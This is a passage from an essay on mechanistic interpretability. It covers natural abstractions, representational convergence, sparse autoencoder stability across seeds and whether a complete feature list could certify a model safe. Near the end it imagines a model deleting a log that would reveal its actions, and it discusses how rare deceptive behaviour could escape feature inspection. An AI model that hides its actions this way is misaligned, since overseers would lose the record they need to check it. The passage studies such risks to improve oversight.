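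A perfect score requires each observation to determine every variable above it, so even one blurred photograph that could show a greyhound or a whippet prevents it. Eisenstat has a more general result for imperfect scores, which *Research directions in condensation* calls the objectivity theorem. It allows for information leaking into neighbouring concepts, but the guarantee weakens as more information leaks.

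"A summary of Condensation" also shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this theory, in which one variable contributes to all the parts and no variable is shared by only some of them. Condensation considers every subset of the parts, so the analyst doesn't have to choose which ones to compare. For 36 points, there are about 69 billion non-empty subsets, though most have nothing to record. The analyst still has to supply the parts, and she might find different concepts if she started with the individual pixels in her photographs rather than with whole photographs.

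### Does nature supply the parts?

The most serious objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis is that ordinary redescriptions of a system can change what its parts share. For example, a short rod has ball A at one end and ball B at the other. The rod lies to the left or right of a wall, and ball A is at the rod's left or right end. The four possibilities are equally likely.

If the parts are the positions of the two balls, either ball's exact position determines which side of the wall the rod is on and which way round it is, so the natural latent contains 2 bits. But a physicist could just as well describe the same rod by the position of its centre and the direction in which it points. Those two quantities are independent, so they share no information and the natural latent is empty. Both descriptions are in common use.

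Wentworth has replied that the universe has a strongly preferred way of being divided, because things mostly affect what is near them. He thinks it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of several distant places. His critics point out that physicists often describe a large collection of particles by its centre of mass, which is such a mixture.

Wentworth's reply seems to rule out many strange divisions. It does less to settle granularity, because there are local parts of every size. A word, a sentence and a chapter are all continuous stretches of text. Two sentences from a book about greyhounds might both be about a particular dog, while two chapters have only the breed in common.

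Distance raises the same difficulty. The speed of a spinning gear is visible from a few feet away but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy, and molecules that are irrelevant to a gas after a minute can matter a great deal after a billionth of a second. Wentworth's early theorems described what survives at an infinite distance, where most of the things people care about have disappeared. *Natural Latents: The Math* presents natural latents as an improvement partly because they handle approximation well, which the earlier work did not. But anyone who uses them to find out what matters "far away" still has to decide how far.

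A further objection is that the theorems compare the information in two variables, and information can be present in a form that nobody can extract. An encrypted message, for example, keeps all its information, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Two networks might therefore technically contain the same natural latent even if one of them has no usable variable for it. Wentworth accepts that his early results left out how minds represent their concepts. This is a large omission for research on features, since a feature is supposed to be something the network uses.

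Some critics also reject the gas as an example. To calculate its entropy in classical physics, a physicist has to divide the possible positions and velocities into small cells and count them, but classical physics doesn't fix their size. These critics conclude that even the standard summary of a gas depends on the observer. This seems right about entropy, whose absolute value changes with the size of the cells, but it is less persuasive about energy, volume and the number of particles, which don't involve counting cells.

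They also argue that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales. An optician can treat light as rays when designing glasses. But where curved glass focuses light into a bright line, ray theory predicts infinite brightness, and only wave theory gives the right pattern. If there is no single theory from which all the others follow smoothly, different minds may have no single description of the world to converge on.

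This is a good objection to the idea that everyone will arrive at a single description. The first part of Wentworth's hypothesis could still be true, since each scale could have its own natural summaries, much as with carbon and its isotopes.

### Whether different networks converge

The second part of the hypothesis predicts that networks trained separately will form similar concepts. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues made a related claim, which they called universality, suggesting that similar features and circuits form in different models. They had found edge and curve detectors in several vision networks, but described this evidence as anecdotal. Edges are also an easy case, because detecting them is an efficient way to encode almost any photograph. Finding edge detectors in many networks is therefore little evidence that those networks also form similar concepts of dog breeds.

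In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that networks trained for different objectives, and even those trained on images and those trained on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks largely agree in their internal representations.

The difficulty is that these networks learn from material people made. People choose what to photograph, how to frame it and what to write in the caption. A vision network and a language model may both have a concept of dogs because dogs form a natural category, or because both learned from people who already sort animals that way. We can't tell which explanation is right by adding more photographs and text if people made all of it.

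*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) develops this into an alternative account. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet markings on flowers that people can't. Bosch and colleagues propose that systems have similar representations to the extent that they face similar constraints, which include their senses, their goals and the data they learn from. They expect to find clusters of systems with similar representations, and no single representation that is best for all systems.

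If every capable system is approaching the same model of reality, the remaining differences between systems should be mostly errors. Bosch and colleagues argue instead that many differences are systematic and useful. A network that identifies dog breeds and one that finds tumours detect different things in an image, but neither has a worse model of the world. Many vision networks also rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape.

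Recent experimental evidence is mixed. Chen and Bonner reported in 2025 that many vision networks share some dimensions of representation with one another and with the human brain, largely regardless of how the networks were built or what they were for. But Bosch and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gifford and others that networks that predicted brain activity well for natural scenes failed on synthetic images. This suggests that some of the apparent agreement comes from testing every system on the same kind of photograph. Bosch and colleagues, whose paper reviews other people's experiments, don't deny that some representations may be universal. The decisive test would use networks trained on much less human data, and few studies have included such networks.

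Most of this evidence is about overall similarity, which is a poor guide to granularity. One common method measures how far apart each network places every pair of inputs, and then checks whether the two sets of distances are correlated. Suppose that two networks see a greyhound, a whippet, a teapot and a kettle:

| Pair | Distance in the first network | Distance in the second network |
|---|---|---|
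| Greyhound and whippet | 0 | 1 |
| Teapot and kettle | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the four pairs of a dog and a vessel | 10 | 10 |

The correlation between the two columns, counting all six pairs, is 0.998. By this measure the networks are almost identical, yet only the second can tell a greyhound from a whippet. Bosch and colleagues make a similar complaint about other common measures. Some allow so much freedom in matching one system to another that they hide real differences, and others average over so many images that they miss a disagreement about a few of them.

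Where their account bears on granularity, it suggests more agreement about coarse distinctions than about fine ones. They expect two people's visual systems to separate faces from other objects in much the same way but to represent particular faces differently. Experience also matters, and they cite studies in which people who had spent years with Pokémon or with cars had developed brain areas that responded specially to them. A greyhound breeder presumably makes distinctions among greyhounds that most people don't.

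If networks follow the same pattern, one trained on kennel club records and one trained on ordinary web pages might classify the same animals as dogs but divide them into different numbers of kinds. Researchers could test this by measuring agreement between networks separately at each level of detail. Strong agreement on "dog" that persisted when the training data changed would be evidence that this level reflects the structure of the world, at least for systems that have to deal with dogs. If agreement on "greyhound" varied with the training data, that would suggest that the finer level depends on what a system has to predict.

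## Whether a model has its own list of features

The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns a preferred level of detail in the world, but a network could also have one of its own. If a language model computed with a variable for "dog" and had none for "greyhound", its computation would favour the coarser description, even if greyhounds are a natural category. Premise 2 says that neither the data nor the model's computation favours one granularity, so it would be false for that model.

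### The strong and weak hypotheses

The boldest version of this idea is the strong feature hypothesis, which Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, reconstructed in order to criticise it. Lewis Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing for himself. He wasn't sure that many researchers would defend the hypothesis if they saw it written down, but he thought a lot of their work relied on it. It combines two claims:

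1. Networks represent all, or nearly all, of the features they use as directions in activation space.
2. Each of those directions has a single meaning, which people can understand without studying the rest of the network.

If the strong hypothesis is true, a long enough list of directions and their meanings would describe everything the network computes. The weak hypothesis is only that networks represent some or many of their features as directions. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak hypothesis and regards the strong one as speculative.

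Some of the evidence comes from linear probes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) cites work in which researchers used them to read sentiment and the state of a game from a network's activations. The board game Othello at first seemed to be an exception. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on it and found that linear probes did badly at telling which squares held black pieces and which held white. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked well when trained to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. The network had its own variable, whose piece it was, and the first researchers had been looking for color instead.

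Changing the activation along a direction can also change what a model does. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet until the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, which suggests that at least some features aren't accidents of one training run. There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to represent features as directions. Most of a network's operations start by taking weighted sums of the activations. A weighted sum measures a position along a direction, so information in this form is the easiest for later layers to use.

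This strongly supports the weak hypothesis, but it doesn't establish the "nearly all" claim. A tool that can detect only directions won't find anything else. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, so that no single direction records which day it is. Even a researcher who understood this circle perfectly could count it as one circular feature, two coordinates or seven days.

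### Smith's objections

Smith first objects that nobody has a clear notion of a simple concept, and he too uses "dog" and "greyhound" as his example. A defender could drop the requirement that features be simple concepts and instead count whatever variables the model uses. Smith agrees that a network might compute entirely with directions even if many of them made no sense to people. That would still refute premise 2, but nobody could confirm that a list was right by checking whether its labels looked simple.

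He also points out that a variable can have a clear function without standing for anything in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which doesn't correspond to any word in the text the program processes. A researcher who labels latents by looking at the texts that activate them would probably be baffled by it. This is a problem for the second claim but not the first, since the counter could still be a direction.

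The same method can mislead even when a latent does respond to something in the text. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that most activated them suggested something more specific. Their granularity seemed to depend on whether he looked at what activated them or at what they did in a particular sentence.

His third objection comes from Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. A cell in a spreadsheet represents a number explicitly. Tacit knowledge is a disposition to behave correctly without any part of the system representing the relevant rule or fact. A chess player may know how knights move because of many small habits, none of which represents the rule. Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through future moves. It might prefer one move because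 of a search 200 moves deep, though perhaps no part of the program represents the reason.

Defenders can reply that the search still consists of explicit steps that each score a position. Smith also says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights. But the example shows that a system can do something intelligent without having a feature for it. If a model's knowledge of greyhounds is partly tacit, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it has a "greyhound" feature.

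The last objection is a regress. If we explain how a model recognises Arabic by saying that it has an Arabic feature, we still have to explain how that feature recognises Arabic, including whether it responds only to the alphabet or also to grammar. If the answer is always another feature that recognises Arabic, the explanation never ends.

The best reply is that a feature doesn't have to understand anything. It could get its meaning from what activates it and what it does, just as the position of a float in a cistern means "full" because of how the float connects to the water and the valve. This stops the regress but creates a problem for the strong hypothesis. A list of labelled directions would no longer be a full description, because it would leave out the connections that each feature's meaning depends on.

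In a later review of his own essay, Smith said he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to any version in which each feature has a single human meaning. He finds the version without that requirement more defensible, though he is still sceptical of it. He also thinks the field has largely moved away from the strong hypothesis, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for exploring a model than for finding its true variables.

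A change of opinion in the field isn't evidence about networks, though, and premise 2 and the strong hypothesis could both be false. For example, a model might have a definite set of variables for dogs but do other things tacitly.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

One way to test whether a list of features belongs to the model is to train a sparse autoencoder twice, changing only the random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. If the two dictionaries contain different latents, the differences can't come from the model, the data or the researcher's settings.

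Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on the same text in the same order. An algorithm matched the latents one-to-one across the dictionaries to maximize total similarity, once using their encoder directions and once using their decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

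The two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their latents. The figure was 30 per cent for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations and shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

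Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they report an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries and worked out how often each latent reappeared. The main experiments differ in several ways:

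| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Dictionaries | 2, then 9 | 3 | 96 |
| Measure | Share of latents with a close match | Average similarity of matched latents | Share of latents that reappear in at least 95% of the other dictionaries |
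| Result | 42% | 0.80 | 52% |

The average similarity of 0.80 and the figure of 42 per cent measure different things. If 60 per cent of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80 even though only 60 per cent counted as shared. This difference doesn't fully explain the gap, because about 83 per cent of Song and colleagues' pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, studied a different part of the model, and picked the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between smaller dictionaries.

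The studies disagree about which dictionary design is most repeatable. Song and colleagues got the best results from dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest values. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries with the older sparsity penalty were more stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, up to 81 per cent of the latents in the older design reappeared almost every time, but those dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. An analyst can therefore get more agreement by choosing a different design, though perhaps with less accurate reconstruction.

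Common latents are the most repeatable. In Song and colleagues' experiment, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest group of latents to 0.96 for the most common. If texts about dogs are much more common than texts about greyhounds, we should expect more agreement on "dog" than on "greyhound", even if the model uses both variables.

### What the unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of latents reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer of the other dictionaries. To see how much these unstable latents mattered, they compared the effects of removing unstable and stable latents. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable ones still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

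The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so the latents weren't just noise. The dictionaries seem to use different axes for the same region.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a toy experiment with 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them squeezed into a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Each latent in the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there were many ways to divide up the plane. A true list of 20 features existed, but the tool couldn't identify it. In a real model, such a region might have no true list, and the results could look much the same.

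More training doesn't seem to fix the problem. The unstable share in their main experiment levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. A dictionary can also reconstruct accurately without being stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched latents was 2 per cent at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million, but reconstruction at 5 million was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary. A dictionary can evidently be usable, as premise 1 requires, long before its latents become stable.

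There is still good evidence that the stable latents reflect something about the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the agreement disappeared. Automated labelling could still produce descriptions that scored well for the random model, so a sensible label is weaker evidence than a repeatable latent.

Repeatability doesn't establish a granularity, however, because every dictionary in such a test has the same width and the same training loss. If the sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, it will do so with every seed. The dictionaries might therefore agree only because they were trained the same way.

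Song and colleagues' toy data suggest a way to use repeatability to find the right width. When dictionaries had 160 latents for 80 true features, most of the features had a close match, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two dictionaries trained from different seeds was only 0.77. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. In a separate toy experiment with exactly as many latents as true features, similarity to the true features was 0.97, and similarity between dictionaries was about as high. So if a model had a definite number of features, agreement between seeds might peak when the dictionaries have that many latents.

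Paulo and Belrose tried several widths and found that agreement fell as the dictionary grew, with no peak at a larger width to suggest the right number of features. This isn't decisive, because some real features are much more common than others. One dictionary could have too many latents for dogs and too few for rare breeds, so agreement might never peak at any single width.

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a different test, in which real features should be recognisable from the model's weights without the texts used to train the dictionary. Suppose someone trains a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations on Wikipedia articles. The autoencoder might well find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, even though learning one would not have helped the model during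 training. The post suggests mixing five latents with five made-up directions that have similar properties, and seeing whether anyone can pick out the latents without using the dataset. If someone can, the model treats the latents' directions in a special way.

### When mathematics guarantees a single dictionary

Dictionaries trained from different seeds might also differ because there is one best dictionary that training doesn't always reach. Mathematicians have studied when data of this kind have only one explanation, a problem they call identifiability.

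Song and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem of this sort. Let $A$ be a dictionary with $m$ latents, and call a list of strengths $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of them aren't zero. The dictionary meets the spark condition if no two different $k$-sparse lists produce the same activation:

$$A\mathbf{f} = A\mathbf{f}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{f} = \mathbf{f}'$$

The theorem guarantees that some set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples determines the dictionary. If two dictionaries of the same size meet the condition and reproduce these examples exactly with $k$-sparse lists, they must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents.

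This answers the claim that there must always be many equally good dictionaries, but the guarantee needs a lot of data. With 16,384 latents and two active at a time, the formula gives about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ examples, or 70 million times the number of tokens in Song and colleagues' experiment. Fewer may be enough in practice. In their smallest toy experiment, with 16 features and three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but they got very close to the true dictionary with 50,000.

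A larger difficulty is that the theorem requires exact reconstruction. The standard dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 explained only about 89 per cent of the variance in the activations. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but they have to assume that there is only one best dictionary.

The data can favour separate "blue" and "square" latents over a single "blue square" latent only if the strengths of blue and square vary relative to each other. Suppose that a model sometimes represents something as strongly blue and only slightly square, and sometimes the reverse. Separate latents can reproduce both cases exactly, but a "blue square" latent can't, because it can only make the whole mixture stronger or weaker. If blue and square always have the same strengths, the composite latent works perfectly,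 and the separate latents are no longer unique, because you could add any fixed vector to all three colours and subtract it from all three shapes without changing any coloured shape.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theorem requires rich combinations of features for a similar reason. If "dog" and whatever distinguishes a greyhound vary independently in strength, the activations contain evidence for treating them as separate features. That would be a fact about the model. But Song and colleagues' theorem compares only dictionaries with the same $m$ and $k$, so it can't determine which width to use. Peng and colleagues' theorem compares different widths, but real models may not meet its assumptions.

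### Why distances alone don't give a granularity

Another theorem points the other way. In 2002, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered rules for sorting things into groups when all you know is the distance between each pair. He asked for three things:

- Changing the units, say from centimetres to inches, shouldn't change the groups.
- Every possible grouping should be the right answer for some set of distances.
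- Moving members of the same group closer together, and different groups further apart, shouldn't change the groups.

Each of these sounds reasonable, but Kleinberg proved that no rule can satisfy all three. Take a greyhound, a whippet and a corgi:

1. By the second demand, some set of distances puts all three dogs in separate groups, and some other set puts them all in one group.
2. Start from the first set. Every distance is between different groups, so by the third demand we can increase any of them and the dogs will stay separate.
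3. Now take the second set and multiply every distance by the same large number, until each is greater than the matching distance in the first set. By the first demand, the dogs are still all together.
4. But step 2 says that with distances this large they must be separate, which is a contradiction.

Some familiar methods avoid the problem by dropping one of the demands. A rule that always returns ten groups doesn't meet the second demand, and a rule that joins anything closer than a fixed distance doesn't meet the first. Researchers make similar choices when they set a dictionary's width or a threshold for feature families.

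Kleinberg's theorem doesn't show that premise 2 is true of networks, though it is sometimes taken to mean that all grouping is arbitrary. A network is more than a set of distances, and its later layers might not respond to differences below a certain size. The model itself would then supply a scale, and there would be no reason to insist on the first demand. The theorem also applies only to rules that return a single set of groups. Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli later showed that if a rule instead returns a whole tree, from individual items up to one large group, exactly one method meets a comparable set of demands. The hard part is then deciding where to cut the tree, as it is with species.

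### Steering with "dog" and with "greyhound"

Experiments on the model's behaviour might settle the matter if distances don't. In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it runs and see how its output changes. Suppose adding the "dog" direction makes a model write about dogs and adding the "greyhound" direction makes it write about greyhounds. This may not be enough to show that both are real features of the model.

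But other directions would pass the same test. Suppose that "greyhound" is the sum of "dog" and a further direction for whatever is special about greyhounds. For small changes, the effects of directions add up. If "dog" raises the score for "barked" by 2, and the extra direction raises the score for "raced" by 3, then "greyhound" raises both. A researcher who knows the effects of "dog" and either of the other two directions can predict the effect of the third by addition or subtraction. So one researcher could list "dog" and "greyhound", another could list "dog" and the extra direction, and no steering experiment that makes only small changes would show that either list is wrong.

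Larger changes could be more informative. If later layers did nothing until the activations had moved a certain distance towards "greyhound", and then responded sharply, that direction would have a special role in the computation. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* mentions a related possibility. A network that stores many features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them, so it might correct small errors in arbitrary directions while letting real features through. Researchers could look for directions that escape this correction. If both "dog" and "greyhound" did, the model would have two granularities of its own.

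### Features that are hard to see

A model's own list could also include features that the usual tools miss. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input. One answer was a linear function of the input and the other was highly non-linear. The network answered both perfectly on new examples. In the layer just before the output, the linear answer accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the non-linear one for about 5 per cent.

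The two answers mattered equally to the task, but a sparse autoencoder's squared error would weight them very differently. If their contributions are roughly separate, a dictionary could explain 90 per cent of the variance and have no latent for the hard answer.

The order of learning explains part of this gap. Networks tend to learn easy features first and to represent them more strongly, and training a network on the hard task first made the gap smaller. Features common in the data have a similar advantage. "Dog" might therefore dominate "greyhound" in the activations because it appeared more often in the training data and the model learned it earlier, not because the model's computation relies on it more.

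Testing features by intervening on them has limits. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same biased methods. An experiment can confirm that a latent matters without revealing what the dictionary left out. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effect of another, so that the first appears to be the only one involved.

Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. A computer can add two encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted total, but someone without the key can't read the numbers from its memory. Such a system uses variables that no ordinary probe would find. Real networks probably don't work like this, since the method is very slow, but the example shows that a computation can use a variable that is hard to read from the activations.

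### Taking the weights apart

All these difficulties arise partly because sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations rather than its weights. The weights determine what the network does with its activations, so they are a more promising place to look for the model's own units. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which tries to divide a network's weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed for any one input. These conditions are meant to produce the shortest description of what the network does.

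This could give researchers a reason to stop splitting. Suppose a layer makes "barked" more likely whenever a text is about a dog, by the same amount for every breed. One part of the weights is enough to do this. We could divide it into two parts that add up to the original, one that responds to greyhounds and one that responds to all other dogs. But only one part is active on each dog text either way, so the division saves nothing. It also makes the description longer. Picking out one part from 1,024 takes 10 bits, and if we split every part in two, picking out one from 2,048 takes 11. A sparse autoencoder might well split "dog" here, because texts about greyhounds have slightly different activations even if the difference doesn't affect what the layer does.

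If the layer also makes "raced" more likely for greyhounds, one simple part can no longer do everything the layer does, so the description needs at least two. In this example the number of parts depends on how many different things the layer does, as a defender of discovered features would want.

The boundaries are less certain, because there are two ways to divide the same weights:

| | First part | Second part | Active on a greyhound text | Active on a corgi text |
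|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlapping** | Any dog makes "barked" more likely | Greyhounds make "raced" more likely | 2 | 1 |
| **Separate** | Any dog except a greyhound makes "barked" more likely | Greyhounds make both words more likely | 1 | 1 |

Both pairs add up to exactly the same weights. The second uses fewer parts at a time, so a method that searches for the shortest description may select it. This is similar to feature absorption, in which a "dog" feature stops responding to greyhounds. Someone who thinks the first pair is what the layer really does would need a reason other than brevity.

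The method found the right parts in several toy networks whose workings Braun and colleagues already knew. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, a version less sensitive to its settings, and also tested it on toy networks.

Even a perfect version would need a standard of accuracy. If greyhounds made "raced" only slightly more likely, a description that left this out would be shorter and almost always right. As with causal abstraction, researchers must choose the texts and the acceptable error. They must also decide how to balance the number of parts against their simplicity. But once they had made these choices, the model's weights would determine whether one part was enough.

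## What a complete list of features can mean

A description of a network can be right almost all the time and still leave out a dangerous feature. This is a problem for AI safety, because one of the original reasons for looking for features was to list them all and check each one for danger.

Olah's *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 call for research proposals, divides possible safety failures into known and unknown ones. Researchers can write a test for a known problem, such as a model giving instructions for making a weapon, but not for one nobody has thought of. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) points out that "the model will never manipulate us" is a claim about every possible input, while machine learning usually measures average performance on a sample. He suggests that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to make claims about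 all of a model's behaviour. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

Elhage and colleagues had sketched the same idea in "Toy Models of Superposition". In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Everything the model does, it does by means of its features.
2. The list contains all of them.
3. An inspector can tell from each entry whether it could contribute to dangerous behaviour.
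4. No entry could.

Conclusion: the model won't behave dangerously on any input.

Elhage and colleagues expected a capable model to have some features for deception, since a model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour too. They hoped to make subtler claims than that these features are absent, for example that they play no part in certain circuits.

Step 1 is false if a model does some things tacitly, as Smith suspects. The other steps are weak because they assume the list already has the right granularity.

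A coarse enough list easily satisfies step 2. For example, a list with the single entry "whatever the model is computing" leaves nothing out. But it fails at step 3, because no single verdict could cover everything in that entry. Each entry must therefore be fine enough to be dangerous or harmless as a whole.

Very fine entries cause problems at step 4. A model that emails passwords to strangers is dangerous, even though its latents for passwords and for sending email might each be harmless. A list of a million latents has about 500 billion pairs, and some dangers might involve three or more latents. A composite latent for emailing passwords would put this danger on the list, but researchers usually regard composites as a fault.

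### A harmless label on a mixed latent

Imagine a latent labelled "deleting files". In 9,999 of every 10,000 activations, the model is tidying up temporary files. In the other one, it is deleting a log that would have shown what it had done. An inspector who reads 20 random examples will see a dangerous one with probability

$$1 - 0.9999^{20} \approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2 per cent. She would need to read about 30,000 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Reading only the examples that activate the latent most strongly wouldn't help, unless the dangerous cases happened to be among them.

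A finer list seems like the obvious solution, but it depends on how the latent divides. The table assumes that the inspector reads 20 examples of every latent, and that all the dangerous cases fall under one of them:

| Latents for deleting files | Examples read | Chance of seeing a dangerous case | Chance with the same number of random examples from the undivided latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
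| 100, all equally common | 2,000 | 18% | 18% |
| 10, one of which contains only the dangerous cases | 200 | 100% | 2% |

Dividing the latent into 100 equal parts gains almost nothing, because the inspector could have read 2,000 examples of the original latent instead. The division into ten works because the rare cases get their own latent, so the inspector gives them as much attention as the common ones. But training may be least reliable at separating out rare cases. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the rarest latents differed most between dictionaries.

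A finer list also takes longer to check. At one minute per latent, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to check 10 million. A language model could do it much faster, but its labels may be wrong. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that automatic labels for latents involved in counting often missed what those latents did. Even a labeller that wrongly flagged one harmless latent in 1,000 as harmful would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

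### Counting at a stated resolution

If "all the features" has no fixed meaning, researchers could instead state how finely a list divides features and claim that it is complete at that resolution. The clearest example is a feature that varies continuously.

A model might represent the time of day as a circle, so that 23:59 is next to 00:01, as on a 24-hour clock. A latent has only one direction, like a clock hand that can't move. If the permitted error is an angle $e$, each latent covers all the times within $e$ on either side, which is an arc of $2e$. The full circle is $2\pi$ radians, so covering it takes

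$$\frac{2\pi}{2e} = \frac{\pi}{e}$$

latents, rounded up. An error of 0.1 radians, or about 23 minutes, requires 32 latents. An error of 0.01 radians, or a little over two minutes, requires 315. Neither is the true number of time-of-day features, but "these 32 latents cover the time of day to within 23 minutes" is a claim that could be false.

The numbers grow much faster for features with more dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature that occupies $d$ dimensions and always has strength $t$. If at most $k$ latents can be active at once, with $k$ less than $d$, they prove that keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ takes at least

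$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. With one latent active at a time, the exponent is $d-1$. Making the permitted error ten times smaller then multiplies the minimum by 10 for a circle, by 100 for a sphere and by a billion for a feature with ten dimensions. Their definition lets each latent cover two opposite directions, so it requires only half as many latents for the circle, 16 and 158. Standard sparse autoencoders don't allow negative values, so $\pi/e$ is the better figure for them.

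This growth disappears if enough latents can be active together. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can produce any position on the circle exactly, with no more than two active at once. But a single latent pointing at a position between two of these incurs a lower sparsity penalty than the pair, just as a single "blue square" latent does. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such latents therefore lowers the training loss. They argue that the splitting continues until every direction is within an angle of roughly $\lambda/t$ of some latent, where $\lambda$ is the sparsity coefficient. If so, the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ also sets the resolution, as long as the dictionary has enough latents.

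They propose a different kind of sparse autoencoder, in which the basic unit is a group of directions that switch on together. On GPT-2, this design reduced the average absorption rate in the first-letter spelling task from 37.2 to 6.6 per cent, but on the larger Mistral-7B it reduced the rate only from 24.0 to 18.3 per cent. One group can cover the whole circle, so the same circle might count as one group, four latents or 315 latents, and a count means little without both the kind of unit and the resolution.

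The researcher doesn't always have to set the resolution, though. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that had 10 million latents, it found ten latents that recorded this number. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges got wider further along the line.

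The ten latents lie along a curve in the model's activation space. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths specify a point between them, so ten latents are enough to reconstruct the curve well for all 150 character counts. Reconstructing it as well with only one latent active at a time would take far more latents.

Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes had latents with very similar ranges, although the theorem might suggest that larger dictionaries would cut this curve into ever smaller pieces. They call this way of dividing the curve "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line provides a fixed point from which the ranges develop. The model's imprecision may also help explain the similarity. Estimates of the count from probes trained on an early layer were typically off by about five characters, so latents accurate to a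 single character might record distinctions that the model doesn't make at that stage.

This is some of the best evidence against premise 2, since the agreement between dictionaries suggests that one resolution fits the model better than others. But the evidence covers only one variable in one model, and even there the list wasn't completely stable. Three latents covered roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters. One was active for lines of any width, another mostly for wide lines, and the third mostly when the line was nearly full.

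### Searching from the top

Another way to avoid choosing one granularity is to arrange the features in a hierarchy and look more closely only where necessary. Olah hoped that feature families would make this possible. A database with far too many entries to read can still be easy to understand if someone has organised it.

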